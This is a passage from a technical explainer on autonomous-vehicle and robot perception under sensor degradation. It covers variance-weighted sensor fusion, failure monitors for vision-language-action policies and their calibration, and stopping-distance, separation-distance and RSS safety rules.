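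The backup uses the same lidar as one of the AI models, so mud on the lidar could disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Using different software in the backup protects against software errors but not against losing the lidar signal.

### Weighting each sensor by its estimated error

A car doesn't always have to choose one sensor and discard the other. If two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors, the standard way to combine them is to weight each measurement by the inverse of its variance σ²:

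x̂ = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a camera in fog places a stopped car 50 m away with a typical error of 5 m, and radar places it 40 m away with a typical error of 1 m. Variance weighting gives the radar 25 times the camera's weight, so the combined estimate is 40.4 m. A plain average would be 45 m, and so would the weighted estimate if the system wrongly assumed that the camera's error was still 1 m. Variance weighting therefore works only if the estimated variance rises when the sensor degrades.

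Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, trained a driving network to make this kind of adjustment separately for each part of the view. A splash of mud then lowers the weight of the area it covers and leaves the rest of the image in use. The method has four steps:

1. During training, software adds artificial damage to the camera images and lidar scans, and records how severe it is at each point on a scale M from 0 to 1.
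2. The network learns to estimate a variance for each point. The target is the variance for the clean input multiplied by exp(αM). With α = 3, a completely destroyed point should have about 20 times its normal variance.
3. The network multiplies the information from each area by exp(−ηV), where V is the estimated variance and η is a learned scale. Areas with a high variance then have little influence on the planned path.
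4. It compares the overall variances of the camera and the lidar and divides the weight between them, with at least 15% for each.

The test used 36 routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation.

| System | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
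| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Variance weighting | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

TransFuser, an earlier network, learns how to combine the two sensors but doesn't estimate their condition. Variance weighting beat it by 8.5 to 13.7 points. With equal weights, a car with a damaged camera and a working lidar scored no better than one that used the damaged camera alone, since the small difference between them was within the variation between runs. This result shows that a good second sensor can fail to improve performance if the system combines the data badly.

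The variance estimates also responded weakly to some kinds of degradation. A colour shift raised the camera's estimated variance by only about 10%. When the camera lost its signal completely, its estimated variance rose more than 37-fold, but its share of the weight fell by only 11 percentage points. The lidar's share fell by 47 points after a similar loss.

When both sensors were damaged, the network still gave the camera more weight as the damage increased, because the lidar's estimated variance rose faster. The two sensors' weights always add up to one, so they can't show that neither sensor is usable. Tao and colleagues therefore added a separate estimate of the error in the planned path, which a safety system could use as a warning. For a total loss of signal, they recommend an independent check on sensor health or a fallback policy.

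All of these results come from simulation, and the main test used the same types of artificial damage as training. The camera damage included mud, blur and darkness but not fog.

### Thermal cameras for robot arms

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit, so they don't need visible light. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Night VLA*, added one to a real robot arm that already had a colour and depth camera. In one task, the arm had to pick either a hot or a cold bottle, and the bottles looked identical. In the other, it had to dig up a warm object buried under half a centimetre of cat litter. They trained a separate policy for each set of sensors and ran 50 trials per condition. To imitate night, they darkened the colour image digitally and left the other images unchanged.

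Success rates with the arm's safety filter switched on were:

| Sensors | Bottle: normal → dark | Buried object: normal → dark |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 42% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| Colour and depth | 38% → 12% | 24% → 2% |
| Colour and thermal | 86% → 22% | 66% → 48% |
| All three | 82% → 64% | 78% → 72% |

The thermal camera helped in normal light, as expected for tasks that require information about heat. But adding a sensor protects a robot only if the policy also learns to work without the first one. In the dark, the policy with colour and thermal images fell from 86% to 22% on the bottle task, even though darkness didn't affect the thermal image. It evidently still relied on the colour image for part of the task. Yu and colleagues had varied the brightness of the colour images during training to discourage this, but the policy still needed depth images to cope well.

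An extra sensor could also make a policy less accurate. In a mirror test in normal light, the policy with colour and thermal images ignored the reflection of a box in 12 of 20 trials, but the policy that also had depth images did so in only 4. Depth cameras can record a reflection as a real object behind the mirror, which may explain the drop. With the safety filter on, the figures rose to 19 and 15. This improvement is puzzling because the paper counts every action the filter blocks as a failure.

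A thermal camera's perception degrades when an object is as warm as its background, because the object disappears from the image. In the dark, the cold bottle was harder for the arm to locate because its temperature was close to that of the room.

### The dispute over extra sensors

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras alone for automated driving. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that lidar and radar make a car less safe. Electrek (2025) quotes his main objection: "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?"

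Several of the experiments support part of this argument. Equal-weight fusion made a working lidar useless, the depth camera made the mirror problem worse, and the Volkswagen could settle a disagreement only by stopping. In Panwar and colleagues' fog simulation, adding radar to lidar and cameras barely helped.

But a disagreement between sensors is also evidence that one of them is wrong. Removing the lidar ends the disagreement but leaves the camera's error in place. The robot that overestimates its distance from a wall could detect the mistake with a second distance sensor, but with only a camera it would keep driving.

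Which sensor should "win" depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles and each report a false obstacle 2% of the time, with independent errors:

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 2% |
| Brake if either detects an obstacle | 0.01% | about 4% |
| Brake only if both detect it | about 2% | 0.04% |

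Braking when either the camera or the radar detects something cuts the misses a hundredfold but doubles the false alarms. Braking only when both detect something doubles the misses and cuts the false alarms a hundredfold. If one condition, such as heavy spray, made the radar miss 10% of the obstacles that the camera missed, braking on either detection would miss 0.1% of obstacles instead of 0.01%, which is still a tenth of the 1% that the camera alone would miss. Several cameras provide much less of this protection in fog or darkness, which affect all of them, but they do help when a leaf covers one lens.

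Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that a system with weak sensors stops getting safer too early for a car that has to be much safer than a person (Slashdot, *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*). He accepts that people drive with their eyes and that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching human performance or assisting a driver. On the cost of lidar, he replies that each generation of Waymo's hardware has been drastically cheaper than the last (Electrek, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, as Tesla has in the opposite one.

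Musk also said that conflicts between sensors prevented Waymo's cars from driving on highways. By February 2026, Waymo was operating on a growing network of freeways. California barred its driverless cars from freeways that November, but the incidents in ABC News' report involved a construction zone and a highway patrol blockade, and nothing in the report suggests a conflict between sensors. More sensors also don't guarantee that a car understands what it detects. Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, describes unreliable recognition of unusual situations as a problem for both Tesla and Waymo.

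Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles and reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had in the same areas. That result reflects the whole system, including its software and its choice of where and when to drive, so it can't show how much the lidar and radar contributed. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that its system can't be compared statistically with other companies' because there are no comparable safety metrics. Tao and colleagues' simulation also leaves a gap, because it didn't compare a working camera alone with the same camera plus a damaged lidar, the case Musk's argument is about.

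## Measuring the policy's own uncertainty

Besides checking the sensor data, a monitor can check the policy itself for disagreement between the actions it might take, low probabilities for the actions it chooses, or internal signals unlike those from familiar scenes. It can also check for changes in a driving model's written explanation. These signs help only if they grow stronger when the policy is about to fail, and a degraded image can make a policy's actions wrong without making them less consistent.

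### How the signals work

Many VLAs build each movement from random noise, so the same image can lead to different actions. A monitor can run the policy K times on one image and measure the spread of the results:

U = trace(cov(A¹, …, Aᴷ))

Each A is a sampled action plan, and the trace adds up the variance of each number in the plan across the samples. U is small if every sample sends the gripper to the same cup and large if half of them send it to a bowl instead.

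Models that output actions as tokens, the way a language model outputs words, assign each token a probability p. A high −log p means the model output a token to which it had assigned a low probability. A related measure, entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Models such as π0.5 output continuous movements, so they don't provide these probabilities.

A third signal comes from the policy's hidden state, the list of numbers in one of its internal layers. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small classifier that learns from the hidden states of successful and failed episodes. One version gives each time step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values since the start:

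sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here e is the hidden state, g is the classifier's network, and σ maps the network's output to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the total for failed episodes and lowers it for successful ones. The method therefore needs recorded failures, which can be dangerous to collect. Its real-robot test used 30 failures for each of 13 tasks.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid the need for failures by measuring how sensitive the action is to small changes in the network's weights. If the training data firmly determine the right action, slightly different versions of the network should agree on it. Their method has four steps:

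1. It adds a small random matrix to some of the network's weight matrices: W′ = W + (ε/√d)·ABᵀ. A and B are narrow random matrices, d is the number of inputs to the layer, and ε sets the strength.
2. It runs the original network and four altered versions on the same image, with the same random noise.
3. It calculates the variance of their planned actions and averages it over the last five plans.
4. The robot carries out only the original network's action.

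This disturbs the model and leaves the camera image alone. The aim is to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, estimate the same kind of uncertainty from a single finished policy. They compare its current hidden state with those from its training demonstrations. The similarity of two hidden states z and z′ is

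k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

which is 1 for identical states and approaches 0 for distant ones, at a rate set by ℓ. The uncertainty is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

where Z is the set of training states, K holds their similarities to one another, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. With a single training example and a negligible λ, the formula reduces to u = 1 − k². An identical scene then has an uncertainty of 0, a scene with a similarity of 0.5 has 0.75, and a completely unfamiliar one has 1. With many examples, K keeps near-duplicates from counting as separate evidence.

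### Accuracy, timing and computing cost

The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Signal | Tested by | AUROC for failures | First alarm in detected failures | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 10 sampled actions | *SAFE* | 71% | – | π0 takes 1.5 times as long, π0-FAST 2.2 times |
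| Spread of 5 sampled actions | Lee and Har | 81% | 49% of the way through | 4 more samples |
| Token probabilities | *SAFE* | 54–62% | – | Almost none |
| Hidden-state classifier | *SAFE* | 77–78% | Possibly before the failure | Under 1 ms |
| Altered weights | Lee and Har | 87% | 56% of the way through | 4 more runs of the model |
| Distance to training examples | Keller and colleagues | 57–61% on ordinary scenes, 76–79% with disturbed inputs | Not tested | 0.1–1.1 s per scene |

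Only the last row includes tests with degraded images. The others used new tasks, moved objects, or objects and backgrounds with a different appearance.

The rows come from different policies and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. In *SAFE*, the hidden-state classifier beat the best alternative by 4 percentage points on tasks it hadn't been trained on, and altered weights beat sampled actions in all twelve of Lee and Har's simulated test sets. But if each successful episode is paired with each failed one, even a method with an AUROC of 78% rates the successful episode as riskier in more than one pair in five.

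Results on a real robot were less clear. Lee and Har trained an arm to pick up a green cup and then gave it a black one. Altering the weights gave an AUROC of 86%, but a simpler detector of unfamiliar hidden states reached 95%. The strength of the alterations also needed retuning. At half the strength used in simulation, the AUROC on the real arm was 40%, worse than guessing.

An alarm 56% of the way through an episode may come after the failure has begun, because failed episodes often run until time is up. A robot might drop a cup a third of the way through and keep moving long afterward. A useful lead time would be measured from the alarm to the start of the failure, but most of these studies don't record when the failure starts.

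Keller and colleagues' method needed far less computation than training a second policy and measuring where the two disagree, which took about 4.7 s per scene. The faster version of their method reuses signals the policy already computes, so it should add little delay on a working robot.

### Unfamiliar images are not always harmful

Keller and colleagues also measured how well their scores separated disturbed inputs from clean ones. These AUROC figures are about detecting the disturbance, whether or not the policy later failed:

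| Disturbance | Distance, faster version | Distance, slower version | Two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 40% of normal | 80% | 84% | 77% |
| Mild noise | 58% | 59% | 59% |
| Target object 75% covered | 69% | 69% | 60% |
| Wrist camera black | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heavy noise during the task | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Wrist image frozen during the task | 65% | 67% | 70% |

All three scores detected a black image perfectly, but they were much less reliable at detecting a frozen one. A frozen image looks like a normal training image, so its distance from the training examples gives little warning. The timestamp and motion checks on the sensor data are better suited to this fault.

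A high score also doesn't mean that the policy will fail. Mild noise made the wrist image measurably less familiar but caused no observed drop in the policy's success rate. Some disturbances that the slower version detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the policy fail completely. A robot that stopped for every unfamiliar image would therefore stop for many harmless ones.

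The tests used only SmolVLA, in simulation, and didn't include fog or motion blur. Keller and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the score rises before a failure or that its false-alarm rate over a whole episode would be acceptable.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from held-out data, with a bound on the error rate if new data resemble the held-out data. With 99 held-out runs and a false-alarm target of 10%, it works as follows:

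1. Collect 99 successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of runs, α is the target rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90.
5. Use the 90th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a new run exceeds it.

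This works because the score of one more successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

The 10% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have collected. For any one set, the true rate would typically be between about 7% and 13%. Small sets also give crude thresholds. Lee and Har had 20 successful runs on their real arm and a target of 5%, so k was 20 and the threshold was the highest score. With fewer than 19 runs, no score in the set would have been high enough to guarantee 5%.

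The bound limits false alarms in successful runs, but not missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it as well as a good one. *SAFE* varies the threshold over time because its running total can only rise, but the bound still covers only successful runs.

### Why calibration in clear conditions fails in fog

The argument about the 100 places holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the other 99. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. A foggy run violates it because fog can shift the scores up or down.

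Suppose the threshold set from 99 runs in clear air is 0.40, and fog adds 0.20 to every score because the images are unfamiliar. A successful run in fog then raises an alarm if it would have scored above 0.20 in clear air. If 60 of the 99 clear-air runs scored above 0.20, the false-alarm rate in fog would be about 60% instead of 10%.

If fog instead makes all images look alike to the network, the scores may fall. The monitor would then raise few false alarms, but it could also miss most failures. An engineer who checked only the false-alarm rate would conclude that the monitor still worked.

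Lee and Har applied thresholds from familiar scenes to altered ones, and note that the guarantee doesn't extend to the altered scenes. Changing the background made one of the older detectors they tested raise its first alarm earlier, less than 4% of the way through the episode in the failures it detected. The average of its detection rate and correct-clearance rate was 51%, barely better than guessing. The alarms were probably a response to the new background itself.

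Engineers could collect a new set of successful runs in fog, but the threshold would be valid only for a similar mix of fog densities. In severe conditions there may be no successful runs to collect. For example, π0.5 failed every long LIBERO task under the most severe Gaussian blur.

### Calibrating on disturbed runs

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the mismatch by disturbing some of the runs used to train and calibrate *SAFE*'s classifier. They added distracting objects and clutter, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions, then ran the policy again under each change. They tested the result on a real robot arm with new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

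They scored the detectors on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught:

| Detector | Real arm, π0 | Real arm, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| *SAFE* with disturbed runs (*SAFECAST*) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Adding disturbed runs clearly improved *SAFE*. But with π0, raising an alarm on every run got a higher F1 score than either detector, which shows that the improved detector still missed many failures. Constant alarms still aren't a good monitor, because they get a high F1 whenever most runs fail. The scores are averages over nine false-alarm targets, from 10% to 90%, and a well-chosen target could do better than the average.

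*SAFECAST*'s AUROC figures can't be compared with those in the earlier tables. Rajaprakash and colleagues calculated the area only over those nine settings, so a detector that always raises an alarm gets 0 instead of 0.5. On this scale, adding disturbed runs raised the score from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real arm and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST.

The method helps only if the disturbances in the calibration set resemble those the robot will meet. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't restore the formal guarantee. The real-arm tests included changes in lighting but not fog or blur. Some of the simulated tests used LIBERO-Plus, which includes both, but the average scores don't show how well the detector worked on degraded images.

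### Finding the moment when a failure begins

*SAFE* labels every moment of a failed episode as a failure, including the first few seconds, when the robot may have been doing everything right. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) instead went through simulated episodes frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went off course. Because this takes a lot of work, they trained their classifier in two stages. It first learned from patterns in the policy's actions, such as sudden changes of plan, near-stillness or unusually large movements. People then labelled only the small share of episodes on which the classifier was most uncertain.

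On new tasks, the AUROC for individual moments was 91% for π0 and 86% for π0-FAST, up from 77% and 82% with the same type of classifier trained in *SAFE*'s way. It didn't improve for OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time, so its consecutive plans don't overlap and a monitor can't compare them.

At the most accurate threshold, the first alarm came before the average time at which failures began. That is stronger evidence of early warning than a percentage of episode length, but many individual alarms could still have come late. Ma and colleagues also chose the threshold using the test results, which a robot's operator wouldn't have in advance. They used only clean images and left to future work whether an alarm would let the robot recover.

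### How a policy can be confidently wrong

If a* is the correct action and ā is the average of the sampled actions, the average squared error of the samples is

E‖a − a*‖² = ‖ā − a*‖² + trace(cov(a))

The last term is the spread, which a monitor can measure. The other term is the distance between the average action and the correct one, so measuring it requires knowing the correct action.

Suppose blur makes a cup appear 5 cm to the left of its true position. Ten sampled actions might all reach within 2 mm of the same point, 5 cm from the cup. The grasp would look precise and reliable because the spread is so small. Altered versions of the network might also agree, since they all receive the same misleading image.

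Lee and Har's tests with moved objects contain a similar failure. In one episode, the policy picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had stood during training. In another set of tests with moved objects, the policy succeeded 21% of the time. The AUROC there was 48% for sampled actions, no better than guessing, and 64% for altered weights.

Failing policies can look more consistent than successful ones. Ma and colleagues found that π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, with each plan closely matching the last. When their classifier learned only from inconsistent or unusual movements, its AUROC for π0 on new tasks was 31%, so it tended to rate the failing moments as safer than the normal ones. The same training gave 73% for π0-FAST, which more often failed by swinging about, so the usefulness of such a score can depend on how the policy fails.

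Both studies used clean images. Keller and colleagues ran the closest test with degraded images, using a mostly covered target. Disagreement between two policies separated covered from clean scenes only 60% of the time. None of these studies measured the spread of actions in fog or motion blur, so it's unknown how often policies make confident mistakes in those conditions.

### Depth and recent movement predict collisions better

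A monitor for a robot that moves through a building can check directly whether something is in the way instead of measuring the policy's uncertainty. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, compared the two approaches in VLN-SAFE, a benchmark in which agents follow everyday-language directions through simulated homes, such as going downstairs and stopping by the kitchen table. Six agents had collisions in 38.5% to 56.8% of the episodes they completed successfully.

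They then tested which signals predicted a collision within the next three actions:

| Signal | AUROC across the six agents |
|---|---|
| The policy's own scores | 30–67% |
| Free space in the depth image | 76–83% |
| Whether the agent had already got stuck in this position | 86–98% |

Movement history can't predict the first collision at a new spot. When Pham and colleagues left out places where the agent had already got stuck, depth still reached 71–85%, while the policy's scores reached 48–65%. Some results were below 50% because the score fell before a collision instead of rising. A monitor could reverse such a score, but whether it rose or fell varied between agents.

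From these results they built a guard that needs no training and works with any of the policies:

1. Before each forward step, it checks whether an earlier step from the same position and heading got stuck. If so, it blocks the step.
2. It also blocks the step if the depth image shows less than 5 cm of clearance at the end of it.
3. After blocking a step, it looks for the nearest clear heading, up to 90° to either side. It turns the agent that way, tries one step forward and returns control to the policy.
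4. If the depth check blocks three steps in a row, or twelve in an episode, the guard starts letting such steps through so that the agent doesn't get trapped.

In a setting where a collision stops the agent, the guard cut the number of actions that ended in a collision by 62–98% across five agents and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. It took 8.5 ms per action on an ordinary processor. In the more common setting, where an agent slides along the obstacle, the guard cut collisions by 58–88% for four agents and left success rates almost unchanged.

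Much of the reduction came from stopping agents that kept pushing against the same obstacle. For ETP-R1, the agent with the highest success rate in this setting, colliding actions fell from 18.1 to 3.2 per episode, but the number of separate collisions stayed at about 2.6. For three of the other agents, the number of separate collisions rose. The share of episodes that ETP-R1 completed without a collision rose from 29% to 39%, and was 61% when the guard knew the exact position of every obstacle.

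The depth images were also free of fog, glare and noise, and covered the full circle around the agent. With the 0.6 m error from the wall example, the 5 cm clearance check would pass even as the robot touched the wall. The movement check doesn't need a camera, so fog wouldn't affect it, but it works only after the robot has hit something. It also has to recognise a position to within 1 cm, which may be difficult for a real robot whose estimate of its own movement drifts.

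### Whether policies can hold still

A reliable uncertainty score prevents harm only if the robot can respond by doing nothing. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, using six trained policies in a simulated kitchen. They gave each policy an empty instruction in 200 episodes, and the robot started moving in every episode. Five of the policies completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. The sixth rarely completed any task but almost always went to the stove.

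Two of the policies also moved every time they were given an impossible instruction, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes. Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which every instruction comes with a demonstrated movement. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still from the data.

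They tried three remedies:

- Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction never kept the robot still, and it made three of the policies complete unrequested tasks more often.
- A gate compared the first planned movement with the one for an empty instruction and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. It worked for five of the six policies. For π0.5, it blocked 22% of valid instructions and let through 34% of nonsense ones.
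- Extra training on examples of holding still ended unrequested tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless. In two of three training runs the arm still often drifted by 5 cm or more, and impossible instructions still set it moving every time.

The camera images were clean in all of these tests. A policy that has never seen an example of holding still may also keep moving when its image is useless, but testing this needs a separate experiment. One method, based on the gate, is to compare the plan from the current image with the plan from a black one. If they are nearly the same, the image probably isn't guiding the movement.

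*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) used π0-FAST's token probabilities to decide when a robot should request help. A conformal threshold on entropy triggered a request in 12% of the steps in failed episodes and 3% of those in successful ones. A separate small network, which read the whole sequence of token scores and was trained on people's step-by-step labels, triggered a request in 47% and 5%, respectively. Token probabilities therefore contain more information than a single threshold can extract. These tests changed the objects and their positions but didn't degrade the images.

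Keller and colleagues used degraded images to test handing uncertain scenes to a stronger policy trained on the same kinds of disturbance. With the wrist camera black, the stronger policy succeeded in 50% of episodes and the original in none, so a correct alarm was useful. When something partly hid the target object, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the original, so handing over would have lowered the success rate.

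## Setting speed and distance by what the sensors can detect

A car can slow down when it detects that its perception has worsened. It has to be slow enough to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects obstacles, and simple mechanics gives the maximum speed.

Suppose the car travels at speed v and needs t seconds between an obstacle coming within range and the start of braking. It covers v·t in that time. If it then brakes at a constant rate a, it takes v/a seconds to stop at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). With a detection range D, the rule is

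v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ D

and the highest safe speed is

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − a·t

With a reaction time of 0.5 s, this gives:

| Detection range | Braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 6 m/s² (dry road) | 24.0 m/s (86 km/h) |
| 60 m | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 20.0 m/s (72 km/h) |
| 30 m | 6 m/s² | 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 30 m | 4 m/s² | 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) |

Halving the detection range lowers the dry-road speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. For the same reason, failing to slow down when the range drops is dangerous. A car that keeps driving at 24 m/s when its range has fallen to 30 m travels 12 m before it brakes and hits a stationary obstacle at about 19 m/s (68 km/h).

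The reaction time includes any frames that the detector needs to confirm an obstacle. One more second of delay would lower the speed in the top row from 24 to 19.3 m/s.

Noticing the degradation late adds a separate risk. A car at 30 m/s needs 90 m to stop on a dry road. If fog cuts its sensor range to 60 m, it has to slow to 24 m/s, and it travels 30 m for each second before its monitor raises the alarm. Slowing gently at 2 m/s² then takes three seconds and 81 m. With a one-second alarm delay, the car travels 111 m while going too fast to stop for an obstacle at the edge of its range.

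The GlobalAutoRegs record of a 2021 UN working-party session describes work on rules for automated lane keeping at higher speeds, including ways to adapt speed when detection range or braking is impaired. The working party made no decision at that session.

### Detection range is not visibility

A visibility reading looks like a convenient value for D. *Quantile-Physics Hybrid Framework for Safe-Speed Recommendation under Diverse Weather Conditions* (2026) calculates the highest speed at which a vehicle can stop within a human driver's visible range, which it takes from a weather station and caps at 495 feet (151 m).

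Fog can hide an object that is much closer than the visibility distance. In fog with 100 m visibility, a black object against the bright fog has 5% contrast at 100 m. The contrast of a pedestrian's grey clothes, if it is 20% in clear air, falls to 5% at about 46 m. On a dry road, the stopping rule allows 114 km/h for a range of 100 m but about 75 km/h for 46 m. A detector that needs more than 5% contrast would require an even lower speed. Radar, however, may detect a car far beyond the visibility distance.

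A sensor's range also depends on the object it has to detect. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) describes a comparison at a junction in Colorado Springs, where radar detected vehicles at 400 m but misclassified pedestrians and cyclists. Lidar detected pedestrians and cyclists better, but only out to about 100 to 120 m. A car that might meet a pedestrian therefore can't base its speed on its radar's range for vehicles.

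The average distance at first detection is also too high a value for D, since in roughly half of all approaches the detector would not find the obstacle until it was closer than that. A safer value is the distance within which the detector finds the object in nearly every trial and then keeps detecting it. The late drop in confidence that *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* found in simulation also occurred on a real road, at only about 5 mph.

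The shape of the road can shorten sensor range even in perfect weather. In one scenario in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a car's sensor range shrinks from 50 m to 15 m as it approaches the crest of a hill. With the dry-road values above, its safe speed would fall from 78 to 39 km/h. The paper's planner slows the car in advance so it can stop for a stationary vehicle just out of view, instead of relying on a safety filter to brake at the last moment.

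Some manoeuvres need more range than a car's sensors provide. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025) estimates that overtaking on a country road can require up to 900 m of clear view, while current in-vehicle sensors reach about 250 m. Slowing down doesn't solve this, because the oncoming car keeps approaching and overtaking takes longer.

### Protective separation distance for robots

Factories apply the same idea to robot arms, with the added difficulty that the person may walk towards the robot. Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stay at least a protective separation distance from anyone nearby. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

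Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Zᵣ

The formulas are now in a binding annex of ISO 10218, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

If the person is 1 m away, the robot has to choose a speed at which the six terms add up to no more than 1 m. This example assumes a reaction time of 0.1 s, robot braking of 5 m/s² and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the default in *Safe physical HRI* (2019). The robot can move at up to 1.26 m/s if its sensor locates the person to within 5 cm, but at only 0.78 m/s if the error may be 35 cm.

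| Term | What it covers | Good sensing | Poor sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 56 cm | 41 cm |
| Sᵣ | The robot's movement while it reacts | 13 cm | 8 cm |
| Sₛ | The robot's movement while it brakes | 16 cm | 6 cm |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the sensed area before detection | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | 5 cm | 35 cm |
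| Zᵣ | Uncertainty in the robot's position | about 0 | about 0 |

Error in the robot's own position matters little because the joint sensors are accurate. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* puts this error at typically 0.1 mm. The paper attributes error in the person's measured position to sources such as the scanner's low resolution and imperfect alignment of its scans.

Delay is a separate problem from position error, so *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) gives each its own term. If poor sensing also doubled the reaction time in the example to 0.2 s, the speed limit would fall to 0.41 m/s.

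Coarser detection can also increase C. For light curtains, which detect a person crossing a row of beams, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives C = 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. Raising d from 14 to 40 mm adds about 21 cm to the required distance. This distance is harder to calculate for a humanoid robot because its stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, so engineers can only use the longest stopping time they have measured.

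Published examples can understate the required distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 m for a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s, before adding C and the uncertainty in the person's position. It assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 s and travels 5 cm while braking. At constant deceleration, stopping from 5 m/s in 0.1 s would take 25 cm, raising the distance to about 0.44 m.

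The formula protects people only if Z_d is at least as large as the real error. If dust on the scanner raises the error to 35 cm but the software still uses 5 cm, the robot in the example will move at 1.26 m/s with 30 cm too little space. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the robot stops if a person enters an inner zone and speeds up steadily as the person moves towards the edge of an outer one. If the inner zone ends at 1 m and the outer zone at 3 m, the 0.6 m error from the wall example would leave the robot moving at 30% of full speed when the person reached the inner zone.

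### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The car ahead needs some distance to stop, so a car following it doesn't have to treat it as stationary. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) formalises this as a rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving from the driving-technology company Mobileye. RSS also covers cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive manoeuvres.

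The minimum gap is

d = v·ρ + ½·g₁·ρ² + (v + g₁·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the following car's speed, ρ its response time, g₁ the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the least braking it will then apply. The front car's speed is v_f, and b_f is the hardest it is expected to brake. The opening two terms give the distance the following car covers before it brakes, the next one gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the front car is stationary and g₁ is zero, the formula becomes the stopping-distance rule.

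When the gap becomes smaller than d, the following car has to start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions.

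*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) found that the original formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the following car has better brakes, it can hit the front car midway through braking even when its calculated stopping point is safely behind the front car's. The paper extended the formula to cover this case.

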